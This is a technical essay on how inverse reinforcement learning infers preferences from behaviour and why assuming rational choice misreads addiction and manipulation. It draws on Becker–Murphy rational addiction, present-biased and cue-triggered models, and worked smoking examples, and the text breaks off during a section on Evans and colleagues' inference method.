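# Inverse reinforcement learning and the assumption that people act rationally: addiction, manipulation and recommender systems

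## How inverse reinforcement learning infers preferences from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent wants from what it does. An IRL method takes a record of behaviour, such as the routes a driver chose over several weeks, and produces a reward function, which gives each situation and action a number representing how much the agent values it. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a programmer writes the reward function and the computer looks for behaviour that scores well under it. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) describe IRL as roughly corresponding to revealed preference, the principle in economics that people's choices show their preferences.

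Any method that infers what people want from what they do must assume something about how wants lead to actions. The standard assumption is that people act rationally, apart from some random mistakes. Critics argue that such a model cannot represent addiction or manipulation, where what people do seems to differ from what they want. This criticism is ambiguous, and clarifying it requires some of the technical details of inverse reinforcement learning.

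### A decision problem and its inverse

A person who decides at each morning's coffee break whether to smoke faces a problem that researchers usually describe as a Markov decision process. The state is the part of the situation that matters for the decision, in this case whether today's craving is weak or strong. The actions are smoking and abstaining. Transitions are the probabilities of tomorrow's state given today's state and action. For example, a cigarette today makes a strong craving tomorrow more likely. The reward is a number representing the relief a cigarette brings or the irritation of going without. Discounting shrinks later rewards, so with a discount factor γ of 0.9 per day, a reward a week away counts for 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of the same reward now. A policy is a rule for acting in each state, such as "smoke when the craving is strong", and it may involve chance.

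The value of taking action a in state s, written Q(s, a), combines the immediate reward with everything that follows if the person chooses as well as possible from then on:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state)

A perfectly rational person always takes the action with the highest Q. A computer can work out that policy from the reward function, at least for problems of moderate size.

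*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) takes its statement of the inverse problem from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who posed it in 1998: given measurements of an agent's behaviour over time, measurements of what the agent senses, and a model of the environment, determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. In the coffee break example, the researcher has the states, the actions, the transitions and a log of cigarettes, and has to infer the reward function R.

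People use IRL for two different purposes. Some want a machine to copy a skill, and for them the reward function is a means and need not be the right one. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, guarantee performance close to an expert's but concede that their algorithm may never recover the expert's actual reward. Others want to know what a person prefers, usually in order to help. Success at copying is little evidence of success at inferring preferences, because a machine could imitate a smoker perfectly without learning whether the smoker wants to quit.

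### From optimal experts to noisy ones

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, were the first to treat the problem in machine learning. They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and characterised the set of all reward functions that would make it so. That set is large and always includes useless ones, such as a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every possible behaviour equally good and therefore optimal. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and used a heuristic to choose among the rewards that fit, preferring one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible.

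Ramachandran and Amir replaced the single answer with a probability distribution over reward functions. Their Bayesian method starts from a prior, which describes which reward functions are plausible before any data come in, and updates it on each observed action. It allows for an expert who makes mistakes. They tested it on randomly generated problems with between 10 and 1,000 states, using two kinds of simulated agent that fell slightly short of optimal. One had stopped learning early, and the other maximised reward over a limited number of steps. The method came closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, so the framework tolerates at least mild irrationality.

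Most later work builds on the version in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), which assigns probabilities to whole sequences of actions. A sequence's probability rises exponentially with its total reward. This differs from a step-by-step model when options branch. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first turn. A model of turn-by-turn choice gives the route with its own first turn a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, while the maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third.

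Ziebart and colleagues then fitted the model to GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles of driving on a network of over 300,000 road segments. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route matched about 79% of the distance drivers actually covered, compared with 72% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. The model did well, but the test measured only prediction, and the setting was easy because taxi drivers' choices of route probably don't often conflict with what they want.

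### The softmax rule

Most of these methods share one idea about mistakes. Better actions are more likely, worse ones are less likely, and nothing else about an action affects how often a person takes it by accident. The usual formula is the softmax rule, also called Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | s) = exp(α·Q(s, a)) ÷ [the sum of exp(α·Q(s, b)) over all available actions b]

The number α is the rationality parameter. At α = 0 the person picks uniformly at random, and as α grows the probability that they choose the best action approaches 1. With only two actions, the log odds of choosing one over the other equal α times the difference in their values.

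The rule turns a log of behaviour into evidence. For a candidate reward function R, compute Q, read off the probability of each observed action, and multiply:

Likelihood of R = P(a₁ | s₁) × P(a₂ | s₂) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ)

Bayesian IRL multiplies this likelihood by the prior. Maximum-likelihood methods instead pick the R that makes the likelihood largest, which works better in big environments. Maximum causal entropy IRL, a later refinement by Ziebart, arrives at similar behaviour by adding a bonus for randomness to the agent's objective. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this bonus lets the algorithm model suboptimal actions as random mistakes. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cites several earlier experiments in which the softmax rule predicted human actions well.

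Suppose the smoker smokes at 9 breaks out of 10 and sincerely wishes to quit. For simplicity, this first calculation ignores the future, so Q is just the immediate reward. If p is the probability of smoking, the likelihood of the record is p⁹(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.9. The odds are then 9 to 1, so α times the reward gap must equal ln 9, about 2.2. With α set to 1, the inferred reward for smoking is about 2.2 higher than for abstaining. A gap of the same size in favour of abstaining would make the record 9⁸ (about 43 million) times less likely.

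This calculation leaves out the person's wish to quit, because the data show only whether they smoked on each break. The model counts the single break without a cigarette as the mistake, when it was quite possibly the one time the person managed to do what they meant to do.

Putting the future back in makes the inference stranger. Say the researcher builds in a health cost of 5 units per cigarette, after discounting. The overall gap must still come to 2.2 to match the behaviour, so the immediate pleasure of smoking has to be 7.2. The more harm the model includes, the more the person must love cigarettes. (The data also fix only the product of α and the gap, so α = 0.5 with a gap of 4.4 fits equally well, and a later impossibility theorem pushes this ambiguity much further.)

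Recommender systems often rely on the same assumption when they treat clicks and viewing time as signs of what users like. Training language models from human feedback often does too, since the usual reward model uses a softmax rule to convert people's choices between two answers into scores.

### What "rational" contains

The assumption that people act rationally combines at least five assumptions, which fail in different ways. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, lists three: people have a stable reward function, discount the future exponentially, and can plan. Standard IRL also assumes that their beliefs are correct and that their mistakes have no pattern.

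A fixed reward function can still account for cravings that come and go, because a model can include the craving in the state and assign a larger reward to smoking when the craving is strong. The economic theory of rational addiction relies on a similar approach. A fixed function cannot represent a change in the valuation itself, where the same cigarette in the same state comes to matter more or less to the person than it used to.

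Assuming that people's beliefs are correct is a stronger assumption. In an essay on how IRL goes wrong, Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a cafe that has already closed. A method that assumes the walker knew about the closure must infer another motive, such as a fondness for walks. In another of their examples, a person keeps forgetting passwords, and an algorithm might infer from the keystrokes that the person wants to reset them.

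Full planning means considering all of an action's consequences, however distant. Someone who never thinks past the weekend doesn't weigh today's cigarette against lung disease at sixty. A model that assumes this person plans fully can only explain their smoking by inferring that they hardly mind getting lung disease or that they like tobacco enormously.

In a softmax model, the probability of a mistake depends only on how much worse the chosen option is, whereas temptation reliably pushes people towards the immediate reward. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a person who has nine days to do a tedious task that she may care about, but puts it off until the last possible day. After six days of delay, a model of optimal choice plus softmax noise assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally did it, the estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because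 a high level of noise now explained her whole record. A model that allowed for a different kind of discounting never assigned a high probability to the wrong answer.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a tiny error in the model of behaviour can produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward, but their example requires a person whose quirks fall on exactly the actions in the dataset. Under a smoothness condition that many natural biases satisfy, the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the mismatch between modelled and actual behaviour. This result is encouraging for models that are nearly right, but it doesn't help much with the smoker, because the mismatch is large. If the true reward favours abstaining by 2.2, the softmax model predicts a cigarette at one break in ten, while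 the log shows one at nine breaks in ten.

### Discounting, and why plans fall apart

Of the five assumptions, exponential discounting bears most directly on temptation. A discounting rule sets the weight on a reward that arrives after a delay of t. There are three common ones:

- Exponential: the weight is γᵗ.
- Hyperbolic: the weight is 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means more impatience.
- Quasi-hyperbolic: the weight is 1 for an immediate reward and βδᵗ for anything later. Here δ works like γ, and β, if it is below 1, takes an extra one-time cut out of everything that isn't immediate.

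*Four days later in Cincinnati*, a paper on tests of hyperbolic discounting, traces the quasi-hyperbolic rule to Phelps and Pollak in 1968 and credits economists in the late 1990s with popularising it.

The standard example is a choice between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, and then between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. The present values below use γ = 0.95, k = 0.2, and β = 0.8 with δ = 0.99 (all per day).

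| Rule | $100 now or $110 tomorrow | $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 100 against 104.5: waits | 21.5 against 22.4: waits |
| Hyperbolic | 100 against 91.7: takes the $100 | 14.3 against 15.3: waits |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | 100 against 87.1: takes the $100 | 59.2 against 64.4: waits |

The hyperbolic chooser plans to wait for the $110 but, with these numbers, switches to the $100 when it is five days away. An exponential chooser can be impatient but won't switch in this way, because postponing both payments equally scales their values by the same factor. Impatience alone is also a poor explanation for choosing $100 today over $110 tomorrow. An exponential discounter would need a daily γ below about 0.91 to make that choice, which would make a dollar a year away worth less than a trillionth of a cent.

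People do seem to reverse themselves in this way. According to the economics working paper *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting*, a large literature finds hyperbolic discounting of money, although researchers have questioned whether choices about money measure time preference properly, since people can borrow and save.

In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) give an example closer to ordinary weakness of will. Buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards 30. With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the full plan is initially worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so buying looks worthwhile. Once the person has bought the membership, the remaining steps are worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home is better. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces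 such reversals. An IRL method that assumes exponential discounting can still fit a person who buys the membership and goes home, but unless it treats the behaviour as partly random, it has to assign a positive reward to buying, as if the person enjoyed paying the fee.

### Addiction and manipulation

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) follows several earlier economic models in defining addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems. Habit formation means that consuming more today raises demand tomorrow. A self-control problem means that people consume more today than they would have chosen in advance. The two reinforce each other, because a lapse today strengthens the habit and so increases later use. The same economists' 2026 policy paper, *Digital addiction*, uses nicotine as its example and notes that habit formation alone needn't make anyone worse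 off. Practising the piano is habit-forming in this sense.

The definition is narrower than the clinical one, which also considers harm, and whether it applies to things like social media remains contested. But it helps locate the problem for IRL. A habit can be included in the state, but a self-control problem breaks the rational model because the person makes two conflicting judgements about the same cigarette, one beforehand and one at the break.

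Manipulation is harder to define. As a working definition, influence is manipulative when it changes what someone does by exploiting a false belief, an impulse or a malleable taste, it serves the influencer's objective, and the person would object if they understood how it worked. The last condition separates manipulation from honest persuasion. The definition refers to an objective rather than an intention so that it covers a recommender optimised for viewing time, whether or not software can have intentions.

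The usual IRL set-up has one agent and an environment, so a manipulator has to be modelled as part of the environment's transitions. If a feed is optimised to keep a particular user scrolling and serves more angry posts because they do so, the data show a series of choices to keep reading angry posts, but not whether the user would object. An IRL method attributes all of those choices to the user's own reward function.

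### Three meanings of "cannot represent"

IRL can produce addictive behaviour, because any fixed policy that picks one action in each state, however self-destructive, is optimal for some reward function. The claim that IRL cannot represent addiction is therefore false if it means that the model cannot produce the behaviour. One such reward function gives 1 to the action the policy takes in each state and 0 to every other action. Following the policy then earns the maximum of 1 at every step, and any departure earns less. A similar construction works for random policies under the softmax rule, provided that every action has some chance of occurring. We choose action values whose differences match the observed log-odds, then solve the equation for Q backwards to get the reward.

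The construction needs rewards that attach to actions and a state that includes everything the behaviour depends on, and both conditions can fail in practice. Ramachandran and Amir let rewards depend on the state alone, to avoid overfitting, and such a reward can't favour one of two actions with identical consequences. And if a person's smoking climbs from January to June while the modelled state stays the same, no fixed policy describes the change until the researcher adds the habit to the state. Some of the stronger claims about what rational agents never do also depend on restrictions like these. Peysakhovich writes that a rational agent would never pay to remove options from their own future, as people do when they hire a trainer to drag them out of bed. That holds if the agent's reward depends only on outcomes, but an agent with a reward of 1 for the act of paying the trainer would pay.

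This last reward function is absurd, so a better version of the complaint is that the model can produce the behaviour only with the wrong reward. For example, the softmax model exactly reproduces the behaviour of the smoker who wants to quit but smokes in nine breaks out of ten, by giving smoking a reward 2.2 higher than abstaining. This reward function will predict the next coffee break well, but an assistant that uses it to decide how to help will keep the smoker supplied with cigarettes. More data of the same sort won't fix this, since another thousand breaks at the same rate would only narrow the estimate around 2.2.

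A researcher can respond by widening the model to allow for present bias, but even though the candidates then include the right reward, the data may not be enough to identify it. Suppose two smokers both face a later health cost of 5 per cigarette. The first gets 7.2 units of immediate pleasure and weighs the future fully. The second gets only 4.2 units, but has a β of 0.4 and so feels the harm as 2 at the moment of choice. For both, smoking comes out ahead by 2.2, so with α = 1 both smoke at nine breaks in ten, and an observer could not tell them apart from any log of their breaks. If asked the day before, the first would still choose to smoke, but the second would compare 4.2 with 5 and choose to abstain, because the pleasure and harm would both be in the future. In a related general result, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that if an agent discounts in any non-exponential way, IRL generally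 cannot extract enough information about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy, even with unlimited observations of the agent's behaviour.

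## Addiction as a rational plan: the Becker–Murphy theory and its rivals

Economics has a detailed model of rational choice that produces addiction. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) argue that even strong addictions are usually rational, in the sense that the addict has stable preferences, looks ahead and carries out a consistent plan. The people in their model become addicted, suffer for it, take up the drug again under stress and quit cold turkey, all without making a mistake. Their reward function is also plausible, unlike one that assigns a reward of 1 to whatever people happen to do. The drug is pleasant now, does harm later, and becomes harder to give up the more of it someone has taken.

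In Becker and Murphy's theory, a rational person must be consistent over time but can be arbitrarily impatient, so even someone who ignores the future entirely can count as rational. Becker and Murphy themselves ask whether such a person should be called rational.

### A stock of past consumption

In the model, a person's well-being at any moment is a function u(y, c, S). Here c is current consumption of the addictive good, y is consumption of everything else, and S is a stock that past consumption has built up. The stock grows with use and fades without it:

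Change in S per unit of time = c − d·S

The depreciation rate d measures how quickly the physical and mental effects of past use wear off. (The full version also lets people spend money on running the stock down, which could stand for a course of treatment.)

For a harmful good, the stock of past consumption lowers well-being and earnings, so a long-term smoker feels worse than a new one who smokes the same number of cigarettes. The stock can also increase the extra pleasure from one more cigarette, which is how the model represents craving. For a beneficial habit such as jogging, the stock raises well-being.

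The person chooses how much to consume at each point in life to maximise lifetime well-being, discounted exponentially at a rate r, within a lifetime budget. The best plan is to consume up to the point where the extra pleasure equals what Becker and Murphy call the full price, which is the shop price plus the money value of the future harm. A rational smoker therefore includes the risk of lung disease in the full price of every cigarette, and smokes when the pleasure is worth that price.

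### When a habit takes hold

What Becker and Murphy call potential addiction is simply habit formation. Craving alone doesn't guarantee it. A larger stock makes the next cigarette more attractive, but it also raises the full price, because further damage hurts more when the stock is already high. Craving has to outweigh the higher price, and the condition for this is known as adjacent complementarity:

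(r + 2d) × u_cS > −u_SS

The term u_cS is how much an extra unit of stock raises the marginal pleasure of consumption, and −u_SS is how quickly the marginal harm grows as the stock rises. Both include effects on earnings. A high r or a high d makes the condition easier to meet, because harm adds little to the full price if the person discounts it heavily or if it wears off fast. The condition can hold even when r is zero, so impatience isn't necessary.

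A good that meets this condition is habit-forming, but consumption may still settle at a moderate level. It becomes unstable when the left side exceeds the right by more than d(r + d)·|u_cc|, where |u_cc| is the rate at which the marginal pleasure of consumption falls as consumption rises. To see how the cases are arranged, set r and d to 0.5 per year, |u_cc| to 1 and −u_SS to 0.5625, and vary the strength of craving:

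| Craving (u_cS) | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Below 0.375 | Past use reduces current use |
| 0.375 to 0.708 | A habit forms, and consumption settles at a steady level |
| 0.708 to 0.75 | The steady level becomes a tipping point |
| Above 0.75 | Consumption can jump abruptly |

At a tipping point, consumption stays constant unless something disturbs it. Someone slightly above that point consumes more and more, while someone slightly below it drifts towards abstention. If craving weakens once the stock is large, consumption eventually settles at a high, stable level. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why few people smoke or take cocaine in small, steady amounts, while consumption of alcohol, which is not addictive for many people, varies more continuously from person to person.

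Tipping points also let temporary events have permanent effects. Becker and Murphy's example is a soldier who takes heroin under the stress of fighting in Vietnam. If the war lasts long enough to push the stock past the tipping point, the soldier stays addicted at home. Most addicted veterans stopped after returning, but many did not. Two veterans could therefore have the same reward function and end up living very differently, and an IRL method that left out the stock would wrongly infer that they had different tastes.

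### Why strong addictions end abruptly

When craving is very strong, there is a critical stock at which the best plan changes suddenly. Just above it, the person expects to consume a lot in future, which makes consuming a lot today worthwhile too, because present and future consumption reinforce each other. Just below it, the person expects the addiction to end soon, so consuming today is less worthwhile. A modest price rise or a small change in circumstances can move someone from above the critical stock to below it, and if the resulting drop in consumption is large enough, they stop at once.

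Becker and Murphy conclude that strong addictions end only when a person quits cold turkey, and that weak will is not needed to explain quitting this way. The person accepts a large short-term loss in exchange for a larger long-term gain.

The model can also explain binges if it has two stocks. In Becker and Murphy's account of overeating, these are appetite, which builds up and fades quickly, and weight, which changes slowly and discourages eating. Appetite increases consumption until weight has risen enough to curb it. Eating then falls, appetite fades, and the cycle starts again once weight is low enough.

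### Putting the stock into the state

Turning this theory into an IRL problem requires no new algorithm. Suppose a researcher has a weekly record of how many packs a smoker bought and what they cost. The state is the current stock and price, and the action is the number of packs, c, which we assume the person smokes that week. The stock moves according to a simple rule:

Next week's S = (1 − d)·S + c

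The reward is u(c, S) minus the value the person places on the money spent. The researcher can give u a quadratic form with a few unknown coefficients and fit them to the record with the softmax rule. The policy can now depend on S, so smoking can climb steadily even though the policy stays fixed. The inferred reward can also put a negative weight on the stock, so a researcher using ordinary IRL could conclude that someone dislikes being a smoker and smokes anyway.

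The researcher sees how many packs a person buys but not their stock, so must estimate or assume both d and the starting level. Becker and Murphy also let stressful events and other experiences add to the stock directly, because otherwise all teenagers who had never smoked would start with the same stock of zero. Shopping records rarely include such events. If the government has announced a tax rise, the state must also include the future price. These are ordinary measurement problems, but a more serious difficulty is that people who are not following a consistent plan can leave exactly the same record.

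### One habit, three people

A small example makes this concrete. It is a special case of the model in O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences*, where a person decides each period whether to use a drug. Here the stock wears off in a day, so a person is either clean or hooked. Using today makes them hooked tomorrow, and abstaining makes them clean. The daily rewards are:

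| | Use | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 9 | 5 |
| Hooked | 2 | −4 |

Being hooked makes both options worse, but it also widens the gap between them from 4 to 6. The first effect is harm and the second is craving, as in Becker and Murphy's theory.

Suppose first that a rational person has a daily discount factor of 0.5. Once they are hooked, using forever is worth 2 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 4. When they are clean, starting to use and never stopping is worth 9 + 0.5 × 4 = 11, while staying clean forever is worth 5 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 10, so they start. Quitting later would mean a day at −4 and then, at best, a clean state worth 11, for a total of −4 + 0.5 × 11 = 1.5. That is less than the 4 from continuing to use, so they never quit, and the addiction is what they want given how little they care about the future.

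Suppose a present-biased person has a long-run factor δ of 0.9 and a present-bias factor β of 0.45. By the long-run factor alone, staying clean is worth 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50, while starting and never quitting is worth 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 27. Even someone already hooked should quit, since quitting is worth −4 + 0.9 × 50 = 41 and using forever is worth 20.

At the moment of choice, however, everything after today counts for less than half. If this person is naive, meaning they don't foresee changing their mind later, they expect to quit tomorrow whatever they do today. When they are clean, using today looks worth 9 + 0.45 × 0.9 × 41 = 25.6 and abstaining looks worth 5 + 0.45 × 0.9 × 50 = 25.25, so they use. The next day they are hooked, and using once more looks worth 18.6, compared with 16.25 for quitting now. They use again, still planning to quit tomorrow, and the same thing happens every day.

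A sophisticated person with the same β and δ foresees this and still uses. They expect to use tomorrow whatever they do today, so staying clean today would only make tomorrow better by 7. That gain is worth about 2.8 now, less than the extra 4 from using today. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe this as a feeling of inevitability.

All three people start immediately and never quit, so their logs are identical. A method that assumes rationality and a discount factor of 0.5 would fit all three logs and treat each person as satisfied. If it assumed a discount factor of 0.9 instead, and took the other rewards as known, it would have to raise the reward for using while hooked from 2 to at least 4.6 to fit the logs.

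Suppose someone now offers each of them, while still clean, a bar that makes it impossible to use from tomorrow onwards:

| Person | Value without the bar | Value with it | Most they would pay for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 11 | 10 | Nothing (would pay 1 to avoid it) |
| Naive | 25.6 | 25.6 | Nothing |
| Sophisticated | 17.1 | 25.6 | 8.5 |

The values are as each person sees them today. Only the sophisticated person would pay. The naive person needs the bar just as much but sees no use for it, because they already expect to stop tomorrow. A refusal to pay is therefore weak evidence that someone's addiction is a rational plan. A better way to tell the naive person from the rational one is to ask both whether they will be using next week and then check.

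### What announced tax rises can test

Becker and Murphy proposed a way to test their theory. Because present and future consumption reinforce each other, a rational addict who learns that cigarettes will cost more next year should start cutting down now, while a completely short-sighted addict would wait until the price went up. In 1994 Becker, Grossman and Murphy found in annual data from US states that cigarette sales were lower when the next year's price was higher.

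Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, found serious problems with that evidence. Smokers would have needed to predict prices a year ahead, but states enacted only 8 of their 160 cigarette tax changes between 1973 and 1996 that far in advance. The data also measured sales rather than consumption, and sales can rise before a price increase because people stockpile. The result changed sign when Gruber and Köszegi allowed each state its own time trend.

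Gruber and Köszegi designed a better test around the gap between the date when a state enacts a tax rise and the date when it takes effect. During those weeks or months, people can know about the higher price but don't yet pay it. To measure smoking rather than purchases, they used US birth records from 1989 to 1996, which show whether the mother smokes and how much, and provide about 4 million observations a year. They compared smoking across states and months, separating the effect of the tax already in force from the effect of a tax enacted but not yet in force.

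Mothers smoked less once their state had enacted a cigarette tax rise. Each dollar of announced tax was associated with an estimated drop of 0.34 cigarettes a day per woman (standard error 0.14), against an average of 1.9 across smokers and non-smokers. Allowing for state-specific trends made the drop somewhat smaller, but it was still statistically significant. Cigarette sales, however, rose. In California, where a 25-cent tax rise took effect in January 1989, monthly sales went from 6.7 packs per person in November to 8.7 in December, then fell to around 6.

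This is good evidence that at least some smokers look ahead, although mothers of newborns are an unusual group. It doesn't show that they carry out consistent plans. Gruber and Köszegi built a second model with the same preferences as Becker and Murphy's but with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, and it also implies cutting down in advance, provided the good is addictive enough. A present-biased smoker who expects to smoke less after the tax rise has less reason to keep the habit strong today. (The clean-or-hooked example is too coarse to show this. Quitting there costs the same one bad day before or after the rise, so a hooked person might as well wait.)

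In principle, researchers could distinguish the two models by comparing how people respond to price changes nearer and further in the future. Gruber and Köszegi's estimate was too imprecise for this comparison, and they say they haven't proved time inconsistency.

The choice of model greatly affects how high a cigarette tax should be. If smokers are rational, the tax should cover only the harm they do to others, which one widely cited estimate put at 33 cents a pack (leaving out second-hand smoke and low birth weight). If they are present-biased, it should also correct for some of the harm they do to themselves. Gruber and Köszegi valued the loss of life expectancy alone at about $30 a pack. They concluded that for smokers with a mild present bias (β = 0.9 per month), the best tax was at least a dollar a pack higher than in the rational model, and higher still for naive smokers.

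That conclusion depends on a value judgement as well as on data. Gruber and Köszegi measure welfare by the smoker's long-run preferences, with β removed. This is reasonable, since people would use those preferences when voting today on a tax that starts tomorrow, but no data on smoking could show that it is the right choice.

### The addict who wants to quit

One early criticism of rational addiction was that it implies addicts are happy, when many are miserable. Becker and Murphy answer that people often become addicted because something bad has happened to them, such as a divorce or the loss of a job, and that these people would be even unhappier without the drug. I think this reply adequately explains the misery, but it doesn't explain regret.

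Many addicts say that they want to stop and can't. Becker and Murphy compare them to single people who say they want to marry but can't. In their view, both will act once they find a way to make the long-term benefits exceed the short-term costs. Failed attempts to quit are then experiments with different methods, and a rational person who doesn't know which method will work should expect several failures.

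Gruber and Köszegi's figures make this hard to accept as a full explanation. The average American smoker in the early 1990s tried to quit about once every eight and a half months, and 54% of serious attempts failed within a week. If these attempts were experiments, people would have to learn very slowly to need so many. Young smokers also predicted their own behaviour badly. Among high-school seniors who smoked, 56% said they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31% of that group had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, those who expected to quit were slightly more likely to be smoking five years later (74%) than those who expected to continue (72%). The naive person in the example would answer this way, but ordinary overoptimism about how hard it is to quit could produce the same numbers.

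Self-control devices are a further problem for the theory. Gruber and Köszegi distinguish these devices, which make smoking less attractive, from quitting aids, which make abstaining less unpleasant and which a rational addict might well buy. In one study, subjects tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette they smoked above a daily limit. A person with consistent preferences has no reason to spoil an option they don't intend to take. Participants in Allcott and colleagues' field experiment on social media also gave up money for limits on their own use.

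O'Donoghue and Rabin raise a different objection, about how addictions begin. Becker and Murphy show that maintaining a severely harmful addiction can be optimal, but they discuss only informally why a rational person would develop one. They suggest that youth or a stressful event triggers it. O'Donoghue and Rabin modelled a period of strong temptation early in life and found that it could get anyone addicted, but that the addiction could be severely harmful only for naive people, who keep putting off quitting.

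Other economists still assume that people plan rationally, but not that they know what a drug will do to them. Smith and Tasnádi (2007), in *A Theory of Natural Addiction*, list this change among the main revisions of the theory, alongside self-control problems and the influence of emotional states. They point out that nearly all the critics retain adjacent complementarity. Becker and Murphy's account of how habits build up has therefore lasted better than their claim that addicts follow a consistent plan. Becker and Murphy themselves concede that some behaviour associated with particular addictions may not be rational.

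### Use as a triggered mistake

Another alternative to the Becker–Murphy theory, besides present bias, comes from *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2004), which starts from the premise that addicts' use is frequently a mistake. Past use makes people sensitive to cues, such as a bar where they used to drink, and these cues can trigger use against their preferences. Addicts know this about themselves and try to manage it.

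The argument rests partly on neuroscience, which *From neuroscience to public policy* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2005) explains for a general audience. The brain has a fast system, involving dopamine, that learns to forecast pleasure from cues. When monkeys were given a signal a few seconds before a reward, their dopamine activity at first followed the reward. Later it followed the signal, in proportion to the reward's expected size. Addictive drugs act on this system directly, so it learns to forecast far more pleasure than the drug delivers. Injecting amphetamine into part of the system made rats want a reward more, but they did not appear to like it more. If the same is true of people, a strong craving is poor evidence of how much someone values the drug.

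In the formal model, a person is in one of several addictive states, numbered from low to high. In each period they choose a way of life, which may expose them to cues (going to parties), avoid many of them (staying at home) or rule out use altogether (residential rehabilitation). They also decide whether to use. In a "cold" mode they carry out this decision, but cues may put them into a "hot" mode in which they use regardless. The appendix to the 2004 article gives the value of being in state s, which in simplified notation is the highest available value of:

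Enjoyment of the way of life + q × (benefit of using) + δ × [(1 − q) × (value of state s − 1) + q × (value of state s + 1)]

Here q is the probability of using. It is 1 for someone who intends to use and 0 in rehabilitation. For anyone else it is the probability of entering the hot mode, which rises with the addictive state. (At the lowest and highest states, the person can stay where they are.)

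This equation looks much like the one for an ordinary rational planner. The person discounts exponentially and correctly foresees their lapses. One could describe the hot mode as a hazard in the environment, like a patch of ice. Yet the person will pay to enter a locked clinic, because it prevents use they don't want. Willingness to pay for restrictions is therefore evidence against Becker and Murphy's rational addict, but it doesn't establish present bias.

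IRL has trouble with this because the log doesn't record which mode a person was in when they chose. Suppose someone goes to a bar every Friday and gets drunk nine times out of ten. They may go to drink, or they may go to see friends and be overtaken by cues. A softmax model infers a strong liking for drink in both cases. The person's other choices are more informative. Someone who moves house to get away from old drinking companions, or who takes a medicine that makes them sick if they drink, probably doesn't want to drink.

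The cue-triggered model accounts for several facts that a theory of consistent planning struggles to explain. In 2000, 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit completely and 41% stopped for at least a day to try to quit, but only 4.7% abstained for more than three months. People often relapse after the worst of withdrawal is over, when a rational planner would already have endured most of the hardship of quitting. They are especially likely to relapse in places where they used to take the drug. *Cue-Triggered Addiction and Natural Recovery* notes that the cue-triggered model doesn't explicitly cover the many addicts who recover naturally, and extends it so that the payoff from use declines with age.

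Bernheim and Rangel argue that taxing an addictive substance can be counterproductive even when people consume too much of it. A higher price doesn't stop someone in the hot mode, and addiction has often already reduced their income, so the tax leaves them with less for everything else. Bernheim and Rangel put more weight on restricting advertising and other cues, and on helping people to regulate themselves. A government that had only a record of cigarette purchases could therefore find support for a tax that ignores the harm smokers do to themselves, for a tax that is a dollar a pack higher, or for relying less on taxes, depending on which theory it used.

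## Inferring preferences from people who give in to temptation

A consistent planner and a present-biased person can have identical smoking records, but they often differ in other behaviour. For example, someone who expects to be tempted may take a longer way home to avoid the shop. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents an inference method that can use this kind of evidence. It infers a person's biases and false beliefs together with their preferences, instead of treating lapses as random noise.

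### A planner who can be tempted

Evans and colleagues keep the softmax rule but change the values that go into it. A reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, which is the hyperbolic rule. The value of taking action a in state s, as judged from d steps beforehand, is:

Value(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + expected Value(s′, a′, d + 1)

Here U is the reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the person expects to take there. The delay d is 0 when the person acts. Naive and sophisticated people differ only in how they predict a′. A naive person assumes their later self will choose with the delay still set to d + 1, and so will weigh everything as they do now. A sophisticated person predicts the later choice with d reset to 0, as it will be when they make that choice.

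The person may also be wrong about the world. The model represents their beliefs as a probability for each possible state, such as a 90% chance that the noodle shop is open, and they update these probabilities based on what they see.

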